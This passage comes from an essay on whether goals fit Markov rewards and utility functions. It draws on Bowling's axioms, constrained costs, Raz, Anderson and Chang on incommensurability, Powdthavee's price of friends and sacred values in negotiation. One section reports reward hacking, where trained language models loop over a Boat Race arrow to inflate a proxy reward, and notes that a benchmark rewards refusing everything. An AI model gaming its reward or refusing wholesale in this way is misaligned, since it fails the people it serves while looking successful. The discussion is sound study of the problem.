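where *γ*(*t*) lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the step. It is easy to see why a Markov reward requires this. With such a reward, the utility of a history is the reward for its first step plus the discounted utility of the rest, *r*(*t*) + *γ*(*t*)*u*(*F*). Both histories begin with the same step, so *r*(*t*) cancels when we subtract one from the other. Bowling and colleagues also prove the converse: any preferences that meet all five conditions have a Markov reward and a discount factor to match.

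An earlier event can make what follows matter less, but it cannot change which continuation is better. If the daughter would rather the watch went to her brother than to a museum, she must still prefer that after learning that he pawned their father's medals. When the factor is 1, she must also not care which of two equally likely futures is delayed, even if she likes one of them far more.

Under the theorem, the discount factor is part of what the person wants, and it can differ from step to step. The theorem also allows fewer changes to rewards than a utility function allows to utilities. A designer can multiply every reward by two without changing the goal, but can't in general add two to every reward. For example, an agent that loses a point for each hour of work has a reason to finish, but if the designer adds two points per hour, the agent gains a point for each hour and has a reason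 to dawdle.

Someone could reject the hypothesis by rejecting any of the five conditions. On the completeness condition, Bowling and colleagues point to the philosopher Ruth Chang's work on virtues such as justice and mercy, which may have no ranking between them. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that the field should relax three assumptions, including the reward hypothesis. Psychologists have shown many times that people's choices break the axioms, and Bowling and colleagues answer that a goal is different from the behaviour of someone pursuing it. That answer works for a person who misjudges a gamble and would like to correct the mistake, but not for a daughter who has thought carefully about two options and still has no ranking of them.

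### A small proof about loyalty

The fifth condition rules out some ordinary wishes. Suppose two cousins, A and B, argue over the furniture, and the household agent has to side with one of them on Monday and again on Tuesday. The daughter doesn't mind which cousin it supports, but she wants it to support the same one both days.

Let the rewards be *a*₁ and *b*₁ for siding with A or B on Monday, and *a*₂ and *b*₂ for Tuesday, with any discount already applied. The four courses have these returns:

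- AA: *a*₁ + *a*₂
- BB: *b*₁ + *b*₂
- AB: *a*₁ + *b*₂
- BA: *b*₁ + *a*₂

The returns of AA and BB add up to *a*₁ + *a*₂ + *b*₁ + *b*₂, and so do the returns of AB and BA. But if both loyal courses beat both disloyal ones, then AA is greater than AB and BB is greater than BA, so the loyal pair must have the larger total. This contradicts the equal totals, so no choice of the four rewards can rank both loyal courses above both disloyal ones.

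A utility function over histories can represent a preference for loyalty by giving 1 to each loyal course and 0 to each disloyal one. These utilities obey all four of the usual axioms and break only the fifth condition. Siding with A on Tuesday is better than siding with B by 1 after a Monday with A, but worse by 1 after a Monday with B. A discount factor can't account for this change because it can shrink a difference but not reverse it.

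The proof illustrates a general result. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) defines a task in three ways: as a set of acceptable policies (a policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state), as a ranking of policies, or as a ranking of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. For each definition, the paper proves that some task in some environment has no Markov reward. In one example, an agent moves between two states and should take a different action in each, and the same kind of sum shows that no Markov reward expresses this task. In another, an agent on a grid may go in any direction as long as it always goes the same way.

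Rewards for single steps can capture some preferences about combinations, at least in part. If the daughter only minds the agent siding with B twice, a reward of 1 for A and 0 for B gives 2 for AA, 1 each for AB and BA, and 0 for BB, so BB comes last. But the designer has to accept that AA scores higher than AB and BA, though the daughter likes all three equally. If those three had the same return, BB would have it too.

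To see how often a task has no matching reward function, Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some sets had no matching reward function, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets are a poor guide to what people want, so we can't infer from this how often real goals lack a matching reward function. Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that takes a task and a fully described environment and either returns a suitable reward function or reports that none exists. However, a task may have a suitable reward function in each of two environments but no single one that works in both.

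### Adding memory

The loyalty problem goes away if the agent's state on Tuesday includes what it did on Monday. The designer can then give 1 point on Tuesday for repeating Monday's choice and nothing for anything else. The table compares this reward with the daughter's utilities and with a memoryless reward of 1 for each day spent on A's side.

| Course | Daughter's utility | Return without memory | Return with memory |
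|---|---|---|---|
| A, then A | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B, then B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A, then B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B, then A | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Bowling and colleagues describe a case about risk that has the same remedy. The agent first receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses whether to receive 0 or 1 next. If it cares enough about a predictable total, it should choose the opposite of the first number, so that the total is always 1. It can only do that if it remembers the first number.

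Language models usually have this memory because the text so far is part of the input for the next word. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) shows that a score for a whole response can be split into rewards for its successive pieces if the state includes the history. The reward for each piece is the change in score it produces, as in the subtraction of utilities above. The loyalty proof therefore doesn't apply to a chatbot that can see its whole conversation, though it does apply to an agent that works for weeks and keeps only a summary of what it did.

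If the state records everything the agent has done, two options a day for 20 days produce more than a million possible histories, and the agent can't learn a separate value for each by trying them all. To account for loyalty to a cousin, the state only has to record whether the agent has so far stayed with A, stayed with B or switched. But the designer has to know that loyalty matters before deciding what to record.

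I think this is where attachments cause the most trouble for step-by-step rewards. The daughter wants her father's watch, and a dealer could supply another of the same make and age that looks identical in a photograph. She values the original for its history. If the agent's state describes only how objects look and work, it doesn't distinguish the two watches, so no reward based on that state can favour one over the other. A utility over full histories can favour the original, as can a reward whose state records which watch is which.

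Some goals depend on what an agent could have done as well as what it did. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) calls these modal tasks and studies them alongside tasks with several objectives and tasks that are sensitive to risk. Tasks in all three classes often have no Markov reward. For example, a requirement that an agent always be able to undo its last sale is a modal task. Two agents could make the same sales, one with a right to cancel them and one without, and a complete record of the sales wouldn't distinguish the agents unless it included the terms.

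### Two meanings of cost

Engineers often write about minimising cost instead of maximising reward. *Constructing a utility function* uses "cost" in one of its senses, a reward with the sign reversed. An agent that minimises the expected value of −*R* makes the same choices as one that maximises the expected value of *R*, so the argument so far applies to both.

In the other use, a cost is a separate quantity that has to stay under a limit. Rawat says that a single reward can omit things such as burden, preferences and rare harms, and lists constraints as a partial remedy. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual method, in which the agent learns to estimate the discounted sum of rewards and, separately, the discounted sum of costs. It then maximises reward minus *λ* times cost, where the multiplier *λ* rises whenever the agent exceeds its cost limit.

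Suppose the household agent can work in three ways, and the daughter sets a limit on expected breakages.

| Way of working | Boxes sorted | Expected breakages | Boxes minus 10 per breakage | Boxes minus 30 per breakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 60 | 1 | 50 | 30 |
| Brisk | 90 | 2 | 70 | 30 |
| Fast | 110 | 4 | 70 | −10 |

With a limit of three breakages, the agent should toss a coin between brisk and fast, which gives 100 boxes on average. With no penalty it would always work fast and exceed the limit, so the multiplier rises. Once the multiplier passes 10, brisk work scores higher than fast work, breakages fall below the limit, and the multiplier can drop again. It settles around 10, so each extra breakage the daughter allowed would let the agent sort 10 more boxes. This value is a shadow price, like the penalty for a needless refusal in a service with a limited help desk. If she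 cuts the limit to 1.5, the agent should toss a coin between careful and brisk, and the shadow price rises to 30 boxes per breakage.

Her limit implied an exchange rate between boxes and broken cups, even though she never had to state one. A limit may be easier to state than an exchange rate, but if she would be shocked to learn that the agent is trading cups for boxes at 30 to 1, the limit has still led to a trade-off she didn't intend. The limit also applies to an average, so a 3% chance of breaking a hundred things counts the same as breaking three for certain.

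Developers handle helpfulness and harm in chatbots this way too. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), a reward model scores how helpful a response is and a separate cost model scores how harmful it is. The method turns the limit on expected harm into a multiplier, uses it to combine the two scores into one "net reward", and shifts the chatbot towards responses that score well on it.

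The multiplier doesn't completely replace the limit. At 10 boxes per breakage, brisk, fast and any mixture of the two all score 70, so the net reward gives the agent no reason to choose the mixture that meets the limit. No single multiplier works for every situation either, because a goal with a limit can break the independence axiom.

Bowling and colleagues prove this with a small example. Suppose hurrying earns 1 point and exceeds a safety limit by one unit, while going slowly earns nothing and stays one unit under the limit. The agent wants as many points as possible without exceeding the limit on average. It therefore prefers a coin flip between hurrying and going slowly, which averages half a point and just meets the limit, to hurrying for certain, which breaks it. Now suppose each option has a 50% chance of being replaced by going slowly. The coin flip then averages a quarter of a point,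 while hurrying averages half a point and no longer breaks the limit, so the preference reverses.

Whether this counts against limits depends on what they are for. A hospital with ten beds has a real limit, so it makes sense for the value of a bed to change with demand. A daughter who dislikes breakages presumably dislikes the second as well as the fourth, but a limit of three puts no penalty on the second. A fixed penalty per breakage may represent her preference better, although she would have to choose its size.

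### When the score becomes the target

Even if suitable numbers exist, a designer still has to find them, and a measure that works well for judging an agent can fail once the agent trains to raise it. Suppose the daughter compares three cleaning firms by the share of surfaces they leave clear. The firms score 60%, 75% and 90%, and she ranks their work in the same order. The measure works because all three firms put things away. An agent that trains on it can reach 100% by throwing everything, including the watch, into a skip. None of the firms did that, so the comparison couldn't show that doing so would score well.

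*UtilityBench* has a similar weakness, because a program that refuses every question still gets a respectable score. This does little harm while nobody submits such a program, but a developer who trained a weak model to maximize the score could end up with one that refuses everything.

Abel and Ho give the example of a runner who wants to finish the Boston Marathon in under four hours and sets herself a daily goal of beating yesterday's time. If she gets a reward for each improvement and no penalty for getting slower, her best plan is to alternate slow and fast days forever. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that extra rewards are sure to leave the best plan unchanged only if they are differences in some measure of progress. The runner then loses as much for slowing down as she gained for speeding up, so a ten-minute improvement followed by a ten-minute relapse gives her no net reward,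 apart from any effect of discounting.

Boat Race, one of the AI Safety Gridworlds that Jan Leike and colleagues published in 2017, tests for the same weakness. The agent moves around a small circular track and gets a reward whenever it crosses an arrow tile in the right direction. The designers want it to complete laps, and they measure its progress with a score hidden from the agent. But the agent can also collect rewards by repeatedly stepping onto an arrow and back off.

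In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned these environments into text and trained language models on the visible reward. The 7-billion and 14-billion-parameter models learned to go back and forth over one arrow. Their visible reward rose to about 22, while their hidden score ended near 0. Completing laps would have earned a hidden score of roughly 50. Training produced this gap between the two measures, since the same models had done badly on both before training and had shown no such gap.

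Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a larger model with no training on the task, completed laps and earned a visible reward of 24 and a hidden score of 48. By visible reward alone, it and the trained models looked about equally good. Çağatan and Zhao attribute the failure to exploration, because the trained models found the loop at once and never tried a lap. That is probably part of the explanation, but the visible rewards differed by only about two points, which suggests that they would have done little to favor laps even if a trained model had tried them.

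Changes to the training method didn't help much. In other environments, the researchers tried giving credit to individual steps, prompting the models to explore, and showing them more of their own history, but the models still settled on the bad strategies. In a separate test without training, explicitly telling one model to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9 to 22. The instruction conveyed something the reward had left out, but this model still did much worse than the one that completed laps unprompted.

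A correct reward isn't always enough either. In Island Navigation, the visible and hidden scores are the same, and the agent loses a point for every step it takes before reaching a goal. Several of the smaller models seem to have mistaken the water for the goal. They learned to walk into it, which ended the run early and so lost them fewer points than wandering about.

*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) defines reward hacking as behaviour that raises the reward used in training (the proxy) while lowering the true reward. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a high proxy reward typically goes with real quality early in a language model's training. As training continues, the model produces responses unlike those the proxy was built from, and superficial features come to dominate the score. In 2022, Leo Gao and colleagues had measured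 true quality first rising and then falling as optimisation of the proxy continued. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives a formula for the loss and uses it to explain why combining several reward models reduces the problem. Combining them doesn't remove it, since reward models that share a blind spot will all reward the same mistake.

Çağatan and Zhao could detect the loop because they had a second score that the models never trained on. The household agent's designers could get a second score by asking the daughter to walk through the house afterwards and rate it. If they then train the agent on her ratings, it may learn to arrange the rooms she is likely to look at, and they will need another way to find out what happened to the watch.

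## Refusing money for a friendship

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that friendship and money have no exchange rate, and that anyone who believes they have one is incapable of being a friend. If he is right, a designer who keeps looking for a better reward is wrong to assume that every good has a right number. A survey that produced a rate between friendship and money would have measured something other than a friend's values.

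Raz calls two options incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good. In an older, weaker sense, the word means only that two things lack a common unit. *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* (Chang, 2013) recounts the Pythagoreans' discovery that whole numbers cannot express the ratio between the side of a square and its diagonal. But the diagonal is still longer than the side. Since things without a common unit can still be ranked, Raz needs a separate argument that friendship and money cannot be.

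### Why a friend says no

*Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends* (Chang, 2001) illustrates Raz's argument with an eccentric billionaire who offers Chang a million dollars to end her friendship with a woman called Eve. Most people would refuse and be indignant at the suggestion that they might accept. Raz thinks this reaction is part of what friendship is, because social conventions determine how friends treat each other. If Eve is depressed, for example, a friend might listen to her, but someone who uses her low mood to extract a favour is not acting as a friend. In Raz's view, someone who would give up Eve's company for money has some other kind of relationship with her.

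In Raz's argument, "money" stands for the things people ordinarily buy with it, such as cars, cruises and good meals. The argument doesn't cover a case where the million would pay for an operation that saves the life of Chang's mother, because the choice is then between a friendship and a life.

People do give up their friends' company for money indirectly. They move to a distant city for a better-paid job, and nobody is offended by the suggestion. Similarly, many accept a higher wage for work that exposes them to a carcinogen, though they would refuse a lump sum for the same exposure. Raz explains the difference by what each act symbolises. Work is part of a life and competes fairly with friendship for a person's time, whereas taking cash for not seeing a friend signals a lack of loyalty. The fact that people often put their careers ahead of their friends therefore does not refute his claim.

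Raz then asks what a friend must believe for her refusal to express respect. She can't believe that the friendship is worth less than the money, or exactly as much. If she believed it was worth more, she should also be willing to buy a friendship, and people refuse that too. The only belief left is that the two are incommensurable, and Raz concludes that nobody can have friends without holding it. Philosophers call this constitutive incommensurability, because the lack of a ranking is supposed to be part of what makes the good what it is.

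Raz thinks that people who put money first are "simply incapable of having friends", but that they are not making a mistake as long as they realise this. In his view, there is no neutral standpoint from which friendship and money either have an exchange rate or lack one, so friends can truly say that there is none while other people truly say that there is.

### Status and weight

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson reaches a similar conclusion but thinks it holds for everyone. *Value in Ethics and Economics* (Anderson, 1995) begins with what people do when they value something. Loving parents are happy when their child succeeds, are alarmed when she is hurt, notice what she needs and consider her welfare when they plan. Admiring a violinist involves different feelings and standards. People stop admiring a musician who turns out to lack skill or dedication, but parents can love an infant who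 has not done anything admirable. Since these attitudes differ in kind, a single figure for how much someone values a child or a violinist would leave out most of what valuing them involves.

Anderson also observes that people treasure ugly, useless gifts because of who gave them. The daughter is attached to her father's stopped watch in the same way.

For Anderson, to judge something good is to judge that it makes sense to value it in a particular way. People test whether their attitudes make sense against their ideals, their conceptions of the kind of person they ought to be. Falling short of an ideal causes shame or guilt rather than the mere disappointment of missing an ordinary pleasure. This gives the friend another reason to refuse the million. If she accepted, she would lose Eve and also become someone she despises, and more money would not make her despise herself less.

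In a 1997 essay that Chang quotes at length, Anderson applies this to comparisons. A judgment that one thing is more valuable than another is supposed to guide what people do or feel. If it cannot, it is neither true nor false, and the goods are incommensurable. Someone torn between her mother and her friends needs to know what she owes each of them in the circumstances, not which of them has more value. Anderson says that money has a weight, so more of it is better, while people have a status, which requires certain treatment. If friends had only weight, a person could make up for betraying one friend by making two new ones.

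Trying to buy such goods may also change them. A Pomona College handout on Anderson's criticism of markets lists her claim that selling some things can make it impossible to value them in other ways. An essay in the Boston Review describes a wedding toast written by a paid professional. The toast may move the couple, but for most people it would mean less once they learned where it came from. Someone who tried to find the price of a toast by buying one would therefore get something slightly different from what they wanted to measure.

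### Could friendship simply be better?

Chang thinks that both arguments fail. Raz's conclusion would disqualify people as friends for harmless thoughts, because a person who judges that Eve's friendship is worth more than a dollar is surely still Eve's friend. If someone considers for the first time whether friendship and money can be compared, and decides that they can, it is hard to believe that this turns all her past friendships into something else. A willingness to give up a friend for a dollar would be much better evidence that she had never been a friend.

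Incommensurability is also symmetrical, so calling a friend and money incommensurable doesn't place the friend above the money. Raz holds that a career in law and a career as a clarinettist are incommensurable, and nobody takes this to mean that law is the better career. When people say that nothing compares to a friend, they usually mean that the friend is far better, much as a critic might call a pianist's performance incomparable. Chang suspects that Raz's argument is appealing because it shifts between this sense, which ranks the friend above the money, and incommensurability, which ranks neither above the other.

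She also denies that someone who thinks friendship is better than money should be willing to buy a friend. A person might care most about avoiding a cash exchange, next about having the friend, and least about having the money. Suppose the friendship counts for 2 points, the money for 1, and the act of trading one for the other for −5. Someone who has the friend scores 2 by keeping her and 1 − 5 = −4 by selling her. Someone who has only the money scores 1 by keeping it and 2 − 5 = −3 by buying a friend. Such a person refuses both trades although she ranks friendship above money. She can still consistently leave the friend for a job in another city worth 3 points, because that involves no cash exchange for a friend. A utility function over histories can represent these preferences, because it can take into account how she came to have what she has.

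Raz himself raised this possibility. He admitted that such a ranking fits people's choices but denied that it describes what they value. He argued that if friendship were simply better, anyone who pursued money instead would be acting against reason, but most people regard such a life as worse in one way and better in another. Chang answers that whether pursuing money is a mistake depends on what else a person has. Someone who has the necessities of life but no close relationships would be making a mistake to choose luxuries over friends if equally likely to get either. Someone who already has many loving relationships may do well to choose some comforts. This answer is fair, but it gives no exchange rate for the cases in between.

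Perhaps people refuse to buy friends only because it is impossible, since a friendship needs a shared history and money can't buy one. Chang imagines a lonely yacht owner who could offer God the yacht in return for a past and a future that include a friend, and thinks the owner would and should make the trade. A defender of Raz could say that this changes the case, because nobody pays the friend for company. The example still shows that a person can want a friendship more than a yacht without failing to understand friendship.

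Chang disagrees with Anderson and argues that a comparison which looks silly in the abstract can have a point when someone has to choose. For example, a charity may need to know whether a Bach concerto is better than a Picasso nude if it can afford to put on the concert or the exhibition but not both. A ranking also does not need a common unit, since one friendship can be at least as good as another in every respect and better in one. Comparing options does not commit anyone to maximising value either, because a person may compare two and settle for one that is good enough. Chang thinks Anderson has mistaken difficulties with common scales and maximising for difficulties with comparison.

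This is a good defence of rankings, but rankings provide much less information than numbers would. Without a unit, they give only an ordinal scale, which can't settle choices that involve risk.

### More money than there is

Chang herself holds that a close friendship is "emphatically better" than a sum of money, meaning that it stays better however much money one adds. She applies this to particular friendships, not to friendship in general. She describes a stilted friendship with a local butcher, with whom she exchanges pleasantries about the weather and the children. That friendship has some value, but she thinks a million dollars' worth of ordinary goods would be better.

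A utility function can represent emphatic betterness if additional money adds less and less utility, up to a limit. Suppose Chang's gain from money can approach 1 unit but never exceed it, and losing Eve's friendship would lower her utility by 5. No offer could then compensate her for the certain loss of that friendship. But a 10% chance of losing it lowers her utility by only 0.5 on average, so enough money would make that risk, or any risk below 20%, worth taking.

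That may reasonably describe someone who takes a well-paid job abroad and hopes the friendship will survive. If she refused every such gamble, whatever the sum and however small the risk to the friendship, her preferences would violate continuity, and no utility function of this kind would represent them.

Raz's defenders have a better answer than insisting on incommensurability. Chang mentions in a note that Warner reads Raz's argument in terms of exclusionary reasons, an idea from Raz's other work. An exclusionary reason is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. For example, a judge who receives a bribe should leave it out of her decision, not weigh it against the merits of the case. On this reading, a friend can agree that Eve is worth more than a dollar, because that belief isn't why she turns the dollar down. The asymmetry is no longer a problem either, since friendship excludes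 the cash as a reason but not the reverse.

This defence gives up Raz's original conclusion, because friendship and money may turn out to be comparable after all. But people still refuse the money, and that matters to anyone who measures preferences by asking for prices. A person who rejects every offer may value the friendship enormously or only modestly, or may not have compared it with money at all. People refuse offers for land and nation in much the same way, and it is just as hard to tell from their refusals how much they value them.

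### Sartre's student

Refusing a trade is different from being unable to rank the options. Chang would not give up her friendship with Eve for money, and she has no doubt that the friendship matters more. Other people are willing to choose between two options but can't say that either is better.

Sartre (1946), in *Existentialism Is a Humanism*, describes a pupil who came to him with such a choice during the Second World War. The Germans had killed the young man's elder brother in 1940, and his father was inclined to collaborate with them. His mother lived alone with him and had no other consolation. He could stay with her or try to reach England and join the Free French Forces to avenge his brother. Staying would certainly help one person, while leaving might help a whole nation, but he might also get stuck indefinitely in a Spanish camp on the way or end up filling in forms in an office.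 Sartre thought no doctrine could decide for him. For instance, the Christian duty to love his neighbour didn't settle whether that meant his mother or his fellow fighters.

Suppose the student has thought it over and can't say that either option is better. Philosophers test whether two such options are exactly equal by improving one of them slightly. If they were equal, the improved option should now be better than the other, just as adding a coin to one of two balanced parcels tips the scales. Suppose the student learns that he would spend a week less in the Spanish camp, which makes leaving a little better than it was. If leaving and staying had been equally good, he should now leave. It seems absurd that a week in a camp could settle the choice, so the two options were not equally good.

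The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) gives the general form of this small-improvement argument. Suppose option A is neither better nor worse than option B, and a slightly improved version, A+, is better than A but not better than B. If A and B were equal, A+ would also be better than B, so they can't be equal. Raz used the argument to compare careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist, and Duncan Luce had published a version about preferences in 1958, crediting Howard Raiffa.

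Two sets of utilities together reproduce the student's position. The numbers are invented, and both columns use the same unit.

| Option | If his mother matters more | If France matters more |
|---|---|---|
| Stay with his mother | 10 | 6 |
| Leave for England | 6 | 10 |
| Leave, with a week less in the camp | 6.1 | 10.1 |

Both columns rank the shorter wait above the longer one, but they differ on whether he should leave at all. Philosophers disagree about what such a pair of columns represents.

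### Four explanations

Some accept the argument and conclude that the options are incomparable, meaning that no relation of better, worse or equal holds between them. The completeness axiom then fails, so representing the student's values takes a set of utility functions rather than one. One option counts as better than another only if every function in the set ranks it higher. This rules out choosing the longer wait when the shorter one is available, but it doesn't settle the rest of the choice. Many philosophers think that reason doesn't settle it either, and that he can only pick an option arbitrarily, though others, including Raz, disagree.

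Incomparability can also lead him into a bad sequence of choices. He plans to leave by the quicker route, decides to stay instead, then changes his mind again and leaves by the slower route. Neither switch gives him something worse than what he has just given up, but he ends up spending an extra week in the camp for no benefit. He can avoid this by remembering the quicker route and refusing to settle for the slower one. An AI agent facing options that cannot be ranked would similarly need to remember the options it had passed up.

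Chang prefers a fourth relation, which she calls parity. She asks whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. Neither seems more creative, but calling them exactly equal would be odd because they were creative in such different ways. To show that they can still be compared, she imagines a line of sculptors, each slightly worse than the one before, from Michelangelo down to someone hopeless. Mozart was clearly more creative than the hopeless sculptor, so the two are comparable. If a small difference in sculpting talent can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, then Mozart is also comparable to each sculptor further up the line, including Michelangelo.

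The same step-by-step argument can be made about the student, starting from a version of leaving in which the border guards are certain to shoot him. The argument is weakest where it assumes that a small change can't make two comparable options incomparable. Adding one grain of sand never seems to turn a few grains into a heap, but adding enough of them does, and many small changes might likewise add up to make the options incomparable.

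Parity rules out a single utility function, just as incomparability does, because one real number can only be greater than, less than or equal to another. The set with two columns fits both cases, so nobody could tell from the numbers whether the student's options are incomparable or on a par. He can defend his choice by appealing to a comparison of the options only if they are on a par. Derek Parfit and James Griffin hold a related view, that two such options are "roughly equal", so a slightly better version of one need not be better than the other. Parfit's example is a literary prize whose judges have to compare two poets with a novelist.

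John Broome suspects that the word "better" is vague, as "bald" is. He would compare staying with a range of versions of leaving, from hopeless to splendid. Staying is better than the hopeless versions and worse than the splendid ones. For some versions in the middle, it is not true that staying is better, nor that leaving is better. Believers in incomparability say both claims are false in these cases, while Broome says they are neither true nor false.

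He argues for this with his "collapsing principle". Applied to the student, the principle is that if "staying is better" is false and "leaving is better" is not false, then leaving is better. Suppose both claims are false in the middle of the zone, and "leaving is better" becomes true only gradually towards the splendid end. Somewhere on the way, "leaving is better" must be neither true nor false, while "staying is better" is still false. But the principle then implies that "leaving is better" is true, which is a contradiction. So incomparability could exist only in a zone with perfectly sharp edges, and few people expect "better" to have those.

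Several philosophers have given counterexamples to the principle, which make Broome's argument less convincing, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Others defend vagueness more simply, arguing that everyone already accepts that evaluative words are vague, so we don't need a more mysterious explanation.

If Broome is right, each column is an acceptable way of making "better" precise. The columns again form a set of utility functions, but now completeness holds within each one, because each ranks every option. The small-improvement argument then fails at its first step, since it isn't true that neither option is better, only unsettled which one is.

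Donald Regan's explanation is that one option is better or they are equal, and people just find it hard to know which. If so, a single utility function exists, and the student has to find out which column is correct. He could give each column a probability and take the weighted average of the scores. At 50% each, staying and leaving both score 8, and leaving with the shorter wait scores 8.1, so the shorter wait should decide his choice. At 52% for the column that favours his mother, staying scores 8.08, leaving 7.92, and leaving with the shorter wait 8.02. The shorter wait then makes no difference to what he should do, but only because staying already scored higher than leaving.

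So ignorance can explain why the student doesn't know what to do, but if his probabilities are definite, it doesn't justify his being unmoved by every small improvement. If ignorance is the problem, more thought or information should help. Some of his difficulty clearly does come from ignorance, since he doesn't know whether he would reach England. But if someone could tell him exactly how both lives would go, he might well still be torn, and one of the other explanations would have to account for that.

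### A price for seeing people

In *Putting a Price Tag on Friendships, Relatives, and Neighbors* (2006), a draft of an article he published in 2008, the economist Nattavudh Powdthavee estimated the monetary value of friendships without asking anyone to sell one. He used the British Household Panel Survey, which follows the same households every year. Interviewers asked people how satisfied they were with life overall, on a scale from 1 to 7, and how often they met friends or relatives who did not live with them. He analysed 54,421 sets of answers from 18,547 people of working age, collected between 1997 and 2003.

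He assumed that a person's answer about satisfaction is a sum of separate influences:

satisfaction = *α* + *β* + *λy* + other influences + error

Here *α* is a constant, *β* is a number of points that depends on how often the person sees friends or relatives, and *y* is annual household income per head in thousands of pounds. Each extra £1,000 therefore adds *λ* points. The other influences include health, marriage, work, education, age and contact with neighbours. A computer finds the values that best fit the answers.

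The price of more contact is the extra income that would leave someone who has less contact equally satisfied. Write *β*₁ for the points that go with less contact, *β*₂ for those that go with more, and *P* for the price. Then

*β*₁ + *λ*(*y* + *P*) = *β*₂ + *λy*

and therefore

*P* = (*β*₂ − *β*₁)/*λ*

In one version of the calculation, people who met friends or relatives on most days reported about 0.38 points more satisfaction than otherwise similar people who did so less than once a month or never. If an extra £1,000 a year added 0.005 points (a round figure for illustration), the price of that difference would be 0.38/0.005 × £1,000 = £76,000 a year. If the extra £1,000 added 0.01 points, the price would halve to £38,000. The result depends on the effect of income as much as on the effect of friends, and a small effect of income produces a high price for anything else valued this way.

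The best-known figure comes from a version that compares each person with themselves in other years, which removes the influence of stable traits such as a cheerful personality. In that version, more contact with friends and relatives was worth up to £85,000 a year, a figure that also appears in the published article, *Putting a price tag on friends, relatives, and neighbours* (2008). The draft put talking to neighbours on most days at about £37,000. Powdthavee cites earlier work by Andrew Clark and Andrew Oswald that used the same approach to value marriage at about £70,000 a year and separation at about minus £170,000.

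### What the £85,000 is a price of

The New Zealand broadcaster RNZ later applied the number to best friends, introducing an interview with Powdthavee under the title *Having a best friend is worth over $150,000 in extra income* (2019). But the figure came from survey questions about how often people met friends or relatives, not about best friends, so a weekly lunch with a disliked uncle counts the same as a weekly lunch with Eve.

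The equation also treats friends as replaceable. If Chang dropped Eve and saw someone else just as often, her predicted satisfaction would not change. Raz and Anderson deny that friends are replaceable, and the survey can't show that they are wrong, because Powdthavee's equation has no term for who the friend is.

The £85,000 figure is shaky even as a price of contact. Powdthavee compares everyone else with people who met friends or relatives less than once a month or never, and that group gave only about 2% of the answers. Comparing people with themselves over time removes the effect of a cheerful temperament, but not of a depression that lifts, after which a person may both go out more and feel more satisfied. A rise in pay often comes with longer hours or more stress, which would hide some of the satisfaction that money alone would bring and so push the price of friends up. Powdthavee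 acknowledges that researchers in this field can't run controlled experiments.

In the formula, each extra £1,000 adds as much satisfaction as the last, whereas in Powdthavee's own model of well-being it adds less. The difference is large for a sum this size, which was far more than most people in Britain lived on. Suppose satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, at 0.2 points for each unit of the logarithm. Making up for 0.38 points would then take an income e^1.9, or about 6.7, times as large. Someone on £10,000 would need about £57,000 more, and someone on £30,000 about £171,000 more. On that assumption, the sum depends on a person's income, even among people who feel the same about their friends.

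A deeper reason not to call the result the value of a friendship is that people can prefer things that do not make them more satisfied. Powdthavee presents life satisfaction as a measure of "experienced utility", or how people's lives feel to them, while the utility function of decision theory represents what they prefer. Sartre's student might be more content at home and still think he ought to go. If Eve became seriously ill, seeing her every day might make Chang's life sadder without giving Chang any reason to stop. The equation estimates the extra income that would go with the same answer on a seven-point scale. As Chang points out, every comparison is made in some respect, so friends and income may be comparable with respect to reported satisfaction even if they are not comparable overall.

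Powdthavee asks whether governments should favour policies that raise incomes or ones that leave people more time outside work, and the average effects of contact and income on satisfaction are still relevant evidence for that choice. A person deciding whether to move away for a better salary could also use them, with caution. Raz would not object, since he thinks friends can accept such indirect exchanges.

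The 18,547 respondents answered one question about their friends and another about their satisfaction, and gave details of their income. Powdthavee calculated the rate afterwards, so none of them had to consider trading a friendship for money. Powdthavee's estimate would have been the same even if all of them had turned down the billionaire's million.

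## Loyalty to land and nation in peace negotiations

Peace negotiators regularly offer money for things that people hold dear. A treaty may ask one side to give up territory and then add aid to soften the loss. If the land has a price, however high, the aid should make the treaty at least slightly more acceptable. Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) tested this with Israelis and Palestinians in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*. Many of them found a deal less acceptable when it included the added benefit.

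### Three versions of a peace deal

The researchers built experiments into surveys of 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students in the West Bank and Gaza. Half of the students identified with Hamas or its smaller ally, Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Many settlers would have to leave their homes to make room for a Palestinian state. The refugees claim a right of return to the land and homes they or their families lost in what is now Israel.

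All the participants opposed compromise on these issues, and some also said that no benefit to their people could ever justify it. Ginges and colleagues call these participants moral absolutists and their commitment a sacred value, which its holder refuses to trade for any amount of money or other material goods. Among the settlers, 46% were absolutists about giving up part of the Land of Israel. More than 80% of the refugees were absolutists about the right of return, and 54% of the students were absolutists about both the right of return and Jerusalem.

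Each participant read one of three versions of a hypothetical deal, chosen at random. The study used six deals in total, all of which would create two states.

| Group | Concession alone | Added benefit | Added symbolic concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank and takes in no refugees | The US gives Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return, which is sacred to them |
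| Refugees | Palestinians give up the right of return | The US and the EU give Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |
| Students | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for ten years | Israel formally gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |

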